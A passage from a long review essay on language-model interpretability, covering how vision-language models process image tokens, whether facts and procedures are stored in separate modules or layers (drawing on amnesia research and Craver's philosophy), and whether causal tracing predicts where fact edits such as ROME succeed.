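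If this is why the models do worse with images, giving the earlier layers the later, more text-like activations should help. To test this, the researchers used a method they call back-patching. They ran the model on an image prompt, saved the image tokens' activations at a later layer, and ran the prompt again with those activations replacing the ones at an earlier layer. Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment.

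The prediction could easily have failed, because activations from one layer can disrupt another. Repeating the back-patching did lower accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each model and task and reported the best, which tends to inflate the result. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, the gains were between 3.2 and 4.6 points, but these also came from a search.

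Extra computation might also explain the improvement, since back-patched activations pass through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, and accuracy improved less in about 79% of settings. But the models had less room to improve on text, which weakens this control. Qwen2-VL already answered 99.2% of the text arithmetic correctly, so it could gain at most 0.8 percentage points.

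Back-patching is least successful on facts, such as those in the glacier example. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, the text control outperformed it in more than half of the settings. In LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues found that back-patching recovered 13% of the accuracy lost on factual questions, less than patches at random positions did. More text-like image tokens may help a model count or read a scene without giving it access to stored facts about the objects there.

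### Are image tokens already usable in early layers?

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, moved activations in the opposite direction. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, they copied the image tokens' activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They concluded that image tokens carry usable meaning from the start, while text tokens acquire it only after passing through most of the network.

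In PaliGemma2-10B, copying early image activations into the last layers raised the score for the correct answer by 3.51. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the same kind of change raised this score by 0.65, but the model's loss also rose slightly, from 19.58 to 20.18, so the higher score may not mean a better answer. The tests used small samples of up to 200 images, and the main prompt always asked how many objects were in the image.

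These results don't contradict the success of back-patching. Early image activations could be good enough for the late layers, and later ones could still be better for the early and middle layers. A simpler explanation of the PaliGemma-3B result would be that the late layers hardly read the image tokens, so almost anything could replace those tokens without changing the output.

Several studies support this explanation in other models. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) set all image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT 7B to zero, one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers was catastrophic, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. Coherent descriptions can still be wrong, so this result doesn't show that they stayed accurate. *YARD* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the models' predictions.

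The most informative evidence comes from Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), who replaced the attention and MLP outputs at image tokens with fixed averages, one group of layers after another, in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*. They also replaced the image tokens' keys and values with averages, so attention in these layers could not carry anything specific about the picture to the question tokens. This did little harm to accuracy in many early and late layers, but it did more in the middle layers, roughly 14–21 of 36 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When the researchers chose which layers to replace so that accuracy on a small validation set fell by no more than 3%, the models kept about 94% of their original accuracy on the full tests with 55% less computation.

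This supports half of what Shanbhag and colleagues claim. Image tokens seem to need little individual processing in the early layers, so they may well be usable when they arrive. However, the late layers' tolerance suggests that the PaliGemma-3B patch would have been harmless even if the early activations had been useless in those layers.

A better experiment would replace the late image tokens with those from a second photograph that shows a different number of objects. The possible explanations then predict different results:

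| Late image tokens replaced with | Late layers ignore image tokens | Late layers read them, and early activations are usable | Late layers read them, but need processed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early activations, same photograph | No change | No change | Worse answer |
| Late activations, second photograph | No change | Second photograph's number | Second photograph's number |
| Early activations, second photograph | No change | Second photograph's number | Worse answer |

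Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran the test in the middle row with other models and tasks. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the result depended on the question. When the model had to name an object, replacing the image tokens still changed the answer in late layers, so the last token must read them directly. When it had to say where one object was relative to another, replacing them stopped changing the answer after the middle layers, because the information had moved to the question's tokens.

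They also show why the experiment should use a second photograph instead of zeros. The patching had shown that the model normally uses the last token's direct attention to the image to name objects in natural photographs. But when they blocked this route, accuracy did not fall, because the model got the information through the question's tokens instead. An ablation can therefore make a route look unused when the model can switch to another.

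The finding that image tokens become text-like only in later layers may also depend on which layers are compared. Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with text tokens from eight layers, not just the same one, and found that image tokens in the earliest layers most resembled text from the middle layers, such as layers 8–16. Comparing only the same layers would therefore make early image tokens seem unlike text when they already resemble text from later layers. Part of the rise in similarity that Nikankin and colleagues measured could then come from text tokens reaching a stage of processing that the image tokens had already reached.

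One test would be to feed image tokens straight from the adapter into the first middle layer that uses them, and compare the accuracy with that of back-patching at the same layer. If the skipped layers add nothing, accuracy should stay the same. If back-patching still helps, the benefit must come from processing in the middle layers or beyond.

### Features that images and text share

The strongest evidence for a common code is that image tokens often match words in context. Krojer and colleagues stored the decoder's activations for nearly three million image captions. For each image token, they found the five closest stored activations and asked GPT-5 whether any of the corresponding words described that part of the picture or something related to it. Across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens had a match. With older methods, which compare the tokens with the model's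 input or output word vectors, the figures were 32% and 24%. The captions mostly describe visible things, which may make matches easier to find, but it seems clear that the older methods missed a lot of shared content.

Similarity between a model's representations of images and words doesn't show that it uses the same directions for both. Rajaram and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-NeXT. They subtracted the average image activation for one kind of object from that for another and added the difference to the image tokens of a new picture. This reliably changed the model's description. For example, when they pushed a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Directions they derived from the words for the same objects worked no better than random ones.

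This is good evidence against the simplest shared code, in which "pizza" has the same direction in images and text. It is weaker evidence against sharing in general, partly because the text directions came from the output vocabulary or from the same layer as the image tokens. If Krojer and colleagues are right, text directions from middle layers might work better on image tokens in early layers.

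A picture and its caption could also contain the same concepts in the same amounts but along different directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) makes this assumption about models that place images and captions in a joint space:

$$x_{\text{image}} = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad x_{\text{text}} = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its directions for images and text. A text direction could then fail on image tokens even though the two modalities encode the same concept.

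The number of shared features also depends on the method used to find them, so a count from one method is a poor guide to how much the network shares. Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders and found that most features responded either to images or to text, with more sharing in deeper layers. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applied two kinds of sparse autoencoder to the same image-text encoders, including CLIP. The standard kind split the features by input type, while a kind that picks features step by step found many that responded to both.

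Learning from images may do little to improve how a model handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compared language models with versions that had also trained on images, using a task that is much easier as a picture than as text. When the task came as text, the visually trained models usually represented its visual structure no better than the original models did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on the text version after it was trained to produce the same activations from the text as from the matching picture. The separation therefore seems to result from the usual training, and further training can reduce it.

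### What happens to pictorial detail

A model might also treat pictures differently by discarding much of their visual information. Some of this loss happens before the images reach the decoder. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that 40–60% of an image's nearest neighbours, the images most similar to it, changed after the images passed through the adapter.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines the value vectors that attention heads in the decoder read from image tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, these vectors became better at separating objects from their background up to layers 14–15 and then got much worse. The best ones scored 46.1 at matching corresponding points on two objects, compared with 36.9 for the vectors entering the decoder. But on three of six tests, even the best scored lower than the original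 image encoder did before it was trained as part of the vision-language model. A representation can lose detail without changing format, so the decline in late layers doesn't show that the decoder has turned the picture into sentences.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when its internal representations still contain the relevant visual detail. When asked which of two pictures matched a third in artistic style, the model was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. A simple comparison of its value vectors would have been right about 81% of the time.

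Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar gap with edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually gave the familiar number. In about half of these errors, a probe on the last token could read the true number with more than 50% confidence in some intermediate layer. Copying the last token's activation from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run had little effect in the middle layers, but the effect jumped at the attention step of layer 27. The model may not use what the last token holds before that step, or attention may have brought the familiar number back from the other tokens, which still came from the normal picture's run.

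## Are facts stored apart from procedures?

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true, such as that the Perito Moreno Glacier is in Argentina, from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Psychologists similarly distinguish declarative memory, which covers facts and events, from procedural memory, which covers skills and habits. This distinction is independent of the one between pictures and words, since people can learn facts and skills from either. Language models need both kinds of knowledge to recall facts and to carry out procedures such as tracing what a program does.

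### Evidence from patients

The best-known evidence comes from H.M., a man who lost the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in an operation for severe epilepsy. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) reports that he could no longer retain new facts or events but could still learn new skills. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* describes how the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember trying before.

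The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a 1980 study in which Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found a similar contrast in reading. Eight patients with amnesia and six controls read aloud sets of three nouns in mirror writing on three consecutive days and again 13 weeks later. Half of the sets were repeated. Everyone became faster even on the sets that were not, which requires skill at reading reversed letters rather than memory for particular words. But the patients did not remember the training.

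This is only a single dissociation, and remembering events might just be harder than learning to read mirror writing. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, also found the reverse pattern. In their task, people see up to three of four tarot cards and guess whether they predict rain or sunshine. According to *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, the two most informative cards predict the weather correctly 75% of the time and the other two 57%. Patients with amnesia learned the task normally but remembered little of the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the neostriatum, a brain region, remembered the session but failed to learn the task.

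Psychologists still disagree about whether people learn the weather task without declarative memory. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* describes the amnesic patients as unimpaired "at least during the first 50 trials". In *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2016) cut the time for each trial from seven seconds to three. Accuracy fell when people studied the cards and the weather together, but not when they guessed and received feedback. In both versions, people with less time could explain less about the task, so accuracy in the feedback version apparently did not depend on that explicit knowledge.

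A single memory system might also explain the results. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* discusses the idea that damage to the temporal lobes changes how fast one system learns. A slow system can't store a one-off event but can still improve a skill over many trials. A system that learns too fast would have trouble with the cards, because each surprising outcome would overturn what it had learned. If amnesia slowed learning and Parkinson's disease sped it up, differences in learning speed alone could produce both patterns. But the study's measurements suggested that people with amnesia learn quickly, so this explanation has little support.

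Facts and skills are also harder to separate than these experiments suggest. H.M. received spoken instructions each time he traced the star, so he relied partly on facts someone had just told him. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes a patient, L.S.J., who lost a lot of factual knowledge, including which artists had made famous works, but kept facts related to her skills in art, music, aviation and driving.

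### When two mechanisms make two kinds

Many neuroscientists concluded from such cases that declarative and procedural memory are different kinds of thing. As Craver reconstructs their argument, damage can disrupt either without the other, so they have distinct mechanisms, and therefore they are distinct kinds. The last step depends on the premise that each instance of a natural kind has only one mechanism, which he calls "No Dissociable Realization".

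Craver argues that this premise needs limits. An injury can destroy one kidney and spare the other, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argued that the self is an illusion, citing among his examples DF, a woman who could not recognise shapes by sight after brain damage but could still put a letter through a slot. Conscious recognition and the visual control of movement therefore seem to have different mechanisms, and Ramachandran inferred that no single self is responsible for both. Craver replies that a self, like a mouse, is an entity, and complex entities normally contain many independent mechanisms. Remembering a fact and exercising a skill, by contrast, are activities, and explaining each one requires a different set of parts.

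Craver requires some further difference in circumstances or history even for activities. Declarative and procedural memory meet this condition because people acquire skills by practising and facts by encountering them, and because skills appear earlier in evolution and in childhood.

The same condition is useful for neural networks. Suppose a model kept a random half of its facts in layer 10 and the rest in layer 20. Damaging one layer could erase its half of the facts and leave the other half intact, but we would have no reason to say that the model had two kinds of knowledge, just as a person's two kidneys are not two kinds of organ.

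### Random sequences and graph searches

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, looked for the human distinction in a transformer with 25 million weights. They compared the MLP blocks with two parts of the attention heads. Leaving out some details, a head's output at token $i$ is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

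where $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$ and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The query and key weights (QK) determine how much token $i$ draws on each other token. The value and output weights (VO) determine what information moves.

The declarative task was to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since the sequences have no pattern, a model can predict them only by remembering them. Each token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, and the first token doesn't count, so the amount a model has memorised is

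$$\text{mem} = \sum_x \max\Big\{0,\; 63\times 11 + \sum_{t=2}^{64}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big\}.$$

A model that guesses uniformly gives every correct token a probability of 1/2048 and scores zero. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 scores $63\times(11-1)=630$ bits per sequence, out of a possible 693.

The procedural task was to search a graph of 32 nodes and write down each step. Breadth-first search visits all the nearest nodes before moving further out, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The test graphs were new to the model, so memorising the training examples would not have been enough.

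Peng and colleagues first trained the whole model on random sequences and breadth-first search. It solved 93.25% of the searches and stored 3.6 bits per weight, roughly the most such a model can hold. They then froze all the weights outside one module and trained that module on either depth-first search or new sequences. The MLP blocks have 15.7 million weights, while QK and VO have 4.2 million each, so they also trained a random subset of the MLP blocks that matched QK and VO in size.

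| Weights trained | Depth-first accuracy | Old sequences kept after learning depth-first search | New sequences learned, bits per trained weight | Breadth-first token accuracy after learning new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 | 22.8% |
| VO | 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 | almost 0% |
| All MLP | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49.0% |
| MLP subset | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 59.5% |

The last column gives accuracy on single tokens when the model sees the correct earlier steps. After learning the new sequences, the model got no searches right when it had to write them in full itself, whichever module had changed.

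At equal size, the attention weights learned the new procedure better and the MLP weights learned the new sequences better. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation, but it concerns what each module can learn rather than where the model stores what it already knows. The division is also far from strict, since VO stored 85% as much per weight as the MLP subset.

QK and VO learned depth-first search equally well, but the model retained 54% of the old sequences after training QK and only 19% after training VO. Training VO also did more harm than training the MLP blocks, even though VO is worse at storing information, which suggests that overwriting isn't the only cause of forgetting. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model uses VO to retrieve sequences stored in the MLP blocks. They found a similar pattern when the model started with a much lighter memory load, so the results don't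 depend on filling it to capacity.

### Reset and recovery

To separate storage from access, Peng and colleagues took a model trained only on random sequences and reset one module to random weights. They then retrained the whole model on 10% of the sequences and tested it on the other 90%. Knowing some random sequences doesn't help predict the rest, so if the model can again reproduce the other 90%, the information must have survived in the weights that were not reset, and retraining must have restored access to it.

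The table shows the highest share of those untrained sequences that the model recovered.

| Amount memorised before the reset | QK reset | VO reset | MLP reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of what QK could hold | 42.45% | 35.39% | 0.00% |
| 75% of what the MLP blocks could hold | 2.91% | 4.89% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 times what the whole model could hold | about 1.8% | about 1.8% | 0.26% |

The recoveries in the first row are strong evidence that much of the information was outside the module that Peng and colleagues reset. The lack of recovery after the MLP reset is weaker evidence that the MLP blocks held everything, because some information might have survived in QK and VO in a form that only the old MLP weights could use, and because the MLP reset destroyed nearly four times as many weights. Recovery after this reset rose slightly at the heaviest loads, which fits the suggestion that attention weights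 store some of what the MLP blocks have no room for, but the amounts are tiny.

A further experiment gives better evidence about access. Peng and colleagues mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search. The share of old sequences that survived rose from 19% to 75.52% for VO, from 54% to 80.14% for QK, and from 28% to 56.34% for the MLP blocks. Relearning 1% of the sequences can't explain gains this large. VO also went from preserving less than the MLP blocks to preserving more, as we would expect if training VO had mostly disrupted access to the old sequences.

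Procedures need a different version of the test, because a model can relearn a search from new examples. Every reset model eventually regained near-perfect breadth-first search, so Peng and colleagues compared how fast the models recovered. Recovery was fastest after an MLP reset, followed by a VO reset, a QK reset, and a reset of all the attention weights. This suggests that most of the procedure survived the loss of the MLP blocks. But a model with random attention weights might be slow to relearn anything.

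Experiments that move weights between models mostly agree. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract procedures, then transferred only some of their weights to a new task. Transferring the attention weights helped most consistently, and in one case transferring them alone beat transferring the whole model by 80 percentage points. For reversed addition, however, transferring the MLP weights worked better. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), transferring only the attention weights also kept most of the benefit on a new task, predicting a chemical property of molecules.

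Attention may also help the MLP blocks to memorise. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) copied one-layer models at intervals during training, froze the attention weights of each copy and trained only its MLP weights. Copies taken later in training reached higher accuracy. Better attention weights may have made the sequences easier to tell apart, although the later copies also started with better-trained MLP weights.

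### The same test in a pretrained model

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. The procedural tasks were predicting a program's output, turning a conversation into a command for a piece of software, and answering questions from a passage even when the passage contradicts what the model has learned. The declarative task was to learn nearly 15,000 facts from trivia and general-knowledge questions.

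| Weights trained | Program output | Software commands | Following a passage | New facts learned | Known facts kept after program training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 29.4% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 67.2% |
| VO | 29.2% | 53.5% | 94.5% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 41.3% | 80.7% | 92.2% | 6.8% |

The difference in learning is even larger here than in the small transformer, and QK learned almost no facts. But Peng and colleagues trained whole modules of different sizes instead of the matched subset they had used before, so size may explain part of the MLP blocks' advantage on facts.

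Another change was that training the MLP blocks now erased more known facts than training VO did. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic procedural tasks make some use of facts, which would keep those facts accessible, as the 1% of old sequences did in the small model. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

Learning new facts through the MLP blocks left most procedural performance intact, but the model got worse at answering questions from a passage. This may be because newly learned facts compete with the answer in the passage, rather than because a stored procedure was damaged.

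### Weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a division inside the MLP weights themselves. They used the curvature of the loss, the number that measures how badly a model predicts its data. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the curvature in that direction is high. If the loss hardly changes, the curvature is low. For a small step $\varepsilon$ in direction $d$ from weights $\theta$ where the loss is at a minimum,

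$$L(\theta+\varepsilon d) \approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,d^\top H d,$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and $d^\top H d$ is the curvature along $d$.

Earlier research associated memorised examples with high curvature, since a small change to the right weights can ruin the model's recall of one passage. But the directions in weight space that serve a single passage have low curvature when averaged over many passages. Suppose 10,000 memorised passages each depend on a different direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. The average curvature of each direction is then only 0.01. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1. Low average curvature can therefore identify directions that matter greatly to very few inputs.

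To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues recorded the activations $a$ entering each weight matrix $W$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output. They calculated the averages $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. If $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are those of $G$, the matrix splits into

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j,$$

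and the curvature of each piece is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total and set the other $C_{ij}$ to zero. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, they made this change to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

The model could recite 99.9% of a test set of memorised training passages exactly before the edit, and 3.4% afterwards. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. General prediction worsened much less. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 19.04 to 22.84. The effect on other tasks varied widely.

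| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Facts about entities from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Trivia questions with an article that gives the answer | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
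| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% |

The two trivia scores are especially useful to compare because the tasks differ mainly in whether the model is given the source text. The model lost 13.2 points without the text, when it had to recall the answer, and 4 points with it.

The edit impaired arithmetic as well as recall of facts, although most people would call adding numbers a procedure. In one school problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised many sums as facts or calculates them with precise machinery that few other inputs use.

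The edit also damaged some facts more than others. Relations that often appear in text, such as a country and its largest city, were barely affected, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original score. The damage therefore seems to depend on how many inputs use a set of weights, rather than on whether those weights support facts or procedures. Arithmetic can thus be damaged along with rare facts even if the model doesn't store sums as facts. If this explanation is right, measuring curvature on text with far more arithmetic should protect arithmetic from the edit, because the directions it uses would then have a higher average curvature.

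A comparison with another edit makes it unlikely that arithmetic and remembered facts are just more fragile than logic, and so suffer most from any damage. Merullo and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet, a method that switches off individual MLP weights to stop a model from reciting chosen passages. The score on multi-step arithmetic was 27.2% after BalancedSubnet, but only 11.6% after the curvature edit. On a task about the correct order of adjectives, however, BalancedSubnet reduced the score from 77.2% to 58.8%, while the curvature edit reduced it only to 72.8%. This is the kind of crossover that Shallice required, so a single scale of fragility can't explain both edits.

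The evidence for a crossover between facts and logic is weaker. BalancedSubnet did better than the curvature edit on trivia from memory (76.6% against 64.8%) but worse on formal fallacies (45.2% against 52.0%), a gap of about 17 questions out of 250.

### Early layers for facts and late layers for reasoning?

Other researchers place the boundary between layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that shallow layers mattered most for retrieval, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning. This pattern, however, depended strongly on the model and on how the researchers measured performance.

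In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They gave it 30 questions that required recall and 30 that required reasoning, such as inferring the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. They concluded that layers 0–6 mainly support recall and layers 17–27 mainly support reasoning.

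The ablations seem to support some separation. Disabling the components previously linked to recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling those linked to reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Random ablations of the same size lowered each by 2%. But with 30 questions per ability, a 15% drop is only four or five questions.

The evidence for a boundary between early and late layers is much weaker. When Fartale and colleagues checked which layers consistently favoured one task across different subsets of their data, the recall layers included 17, 19 and 25, and the only reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, which doesn't match their conclusion. Some components may matter more for one task even if the layers don't divide neatly by depth.

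Differences in activity between layers can also come from the wording of the prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured activity in the same Qwen model on 24 benchmarks. Like Fartale and colleagues, they measured it at the last token of the prompt. The share of near-zero activations in the lowest layers varied between benchmarks, but much of this variation disappeared when they added the same ending, "Answer:", to every prompt. The ranking of benchmarks by this share also changed, correlating only 0.37 with the original ranking. They found no significant difference between benchmarks that mainly require knowledge and those that mainly require reasoning, with or without the added ending.

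Wang and colleagues did find a difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks when they used probes. On two knowledge benchmarks, probes predicted the correct option more accurately in the middle and late layers, before the model had begun to answer. On two reasoning benchmarks, the probes' accuracy stayed close to the baseline in Llama and OLMo models and rose modestly above it in Qwen. The difference may only show that a model often has to write out steps before reaching an answer that requires reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe their results as associations, since they did not intervene on the models.

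### Can boundaries between modules, layers and directions all be right?

All three boundaries could exist in one network, because they divide the same weights in different ways. Every layer contains attention and MLP weights, and every weight matrix contains many directions. The model might store a little-known glacier's location in rarely used directions of the MLP weights in certain layers, and retrieve it through attention. The three boundaries are still distinct, because removing a module, a layer or a set of directions would have different effects.

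The strict versions of these claims don't fit the evidence. Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP weights, but the edit harmed arithmetic, which it should have spared if MLP blocks held only facts. The edited layers are about three-quarters of the way through OLMo-2 7B, well within the range that Fartale and colleagues assign to reasoning in Qwen. If late layers handled only reasoning, the edit should have harmed logic and spared facts, but it harmed recall of facts and largely spared logic. This doesn't prove that the late layers stored the facts, because the edit may have blocked the model's access to facts stored in earlier layers. OLMo may also differ from Qwen.

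The boundary between modules has the best support of the three, because Peng and colleagues tested it by training, resetting and retraining the same modules. But they compared random sequences, an extreme case of remembering, with graph searches, an extreme case of following a procedure. If they had used addition instead of graph searches, the MLP blocks might have mattered more for the procedure, as they did for reversed addition in *Procedural Pretraining*.

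By Craver's standard for activities, memorising random sequences and searching graphs are plausibly two different kinds. Different modules matter most for each, and the model learns the sequences by rote but learns graph search as a rule that works on new graphs. This distinction is much harder to extend to all facts and all procedures. Dividing a model's knowledge by the weight directions it depends on would group addition with the names of chief executives, and might group the largest cities of countries with logic.

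## Does knowing where information is stored predict what happens when it is changed?

Researchers often used successful edits to confirm claims about where a model stores information, until a comparison in 2023 cast doubt on the practice. Suppose a researcher claims that one MLP block stores the Perito Moreno Glacier's country, and rewrites that block's weights so that the model should answer "Chile". If the claim is right, the model should give the new answer however the question is worded, draw the right conclusions from it, and keep its other facts. Researchers used such edits because they look like a stricter test than ablation. Many kinds of damage can stop a model from answering "Argentina", but few changes seem likely to produce "Chile" and alter little else.

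### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. In their form of patching, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Paris" in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model loses the answer, and then restores the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

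$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the probability of "France" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after the restoration, the effect is 0.5.

The main editing method was ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues had published in 2022. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key $k$, which identifies the subject, into a value $v$, which carries facts about it. ROME searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer and then changes $W$ so that the old key produces it. The simplest such change is

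$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-v)\,k^\top}{\lVert k\rVert^2},$$

which gives $W'k = v^*$. For another subject with key $k'$, the output shifts by $(v^*-v)(k\cdot k')/\lVert k\rVert^2$, so the edit disturbs other subjects in proportion to how similar their keys are. ROME reduces this side effect by using statistics about the keys of many other subjects.

Meng and colleagues edited early-to-middle layers because tracing effects were largest there on average. Hase and colleagues instead tested individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could recall, and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better where that fact has a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close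 to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These two percentages exaggerate the failure of tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2%. The link between tracing results and editing success was clearest when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

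Tracing did correctly identify the last token of the subject's name as a good place to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing also pointed to early-to-middle MLP blocks at the end of the name in these models. The best layers for editing overlapped with these but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

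Editing at a good location did not guarantee success. Edits to one-token answers worked in both kinds of model, but edits to longer answers failed much more often in the mask-filling models. Park and Jo had optimised each edit for a blank answer, but these models later process partly filled answers too. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance.

### Why tracing and editing disagree

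Part of the problem may be that tracing gives unstable results for single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the largest effect for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. The fact presumably does not move between layers when the wording changes. A measurement that varies this much could not predict edit success well even if each fact were stored in one place.

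A second explanation is that tracing finds the components that access a fact instead of those that store it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning different components of three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some edits changed the components identified as most important for the output using tracing and similar methods. Others changed the MLP layers that seemed to look up the fact. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fastest. Each set of components had the same number of weights.

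Guo and colleagues found that after edits to the lookup layers, the old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions. The old answers also returned more slowly, or not at all, when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. This retraining test uses the same reasoning as Peng and colleagues' reset-and-recovery test. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

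The result from Guo and colleagues is good evidence that an edit can change how a model answers a question while leaving the old fact recoverable. It doesn't explain why ROME works at so many layers, because they used a different editing method. Locating facts more precisely may also improve edits. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editors guided by causal tracing often disturbed similar facts, and that selecting individual neurons gave better results.

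Hase and colleagues suggested two further explanations: that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit can "override" information from other layers. The first explanation depends on the second, because if several layers store the glacier's country, changing one leaves the others still supplying "Argentina", and the edit succeeds only if it outweighs them.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how an override can work in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

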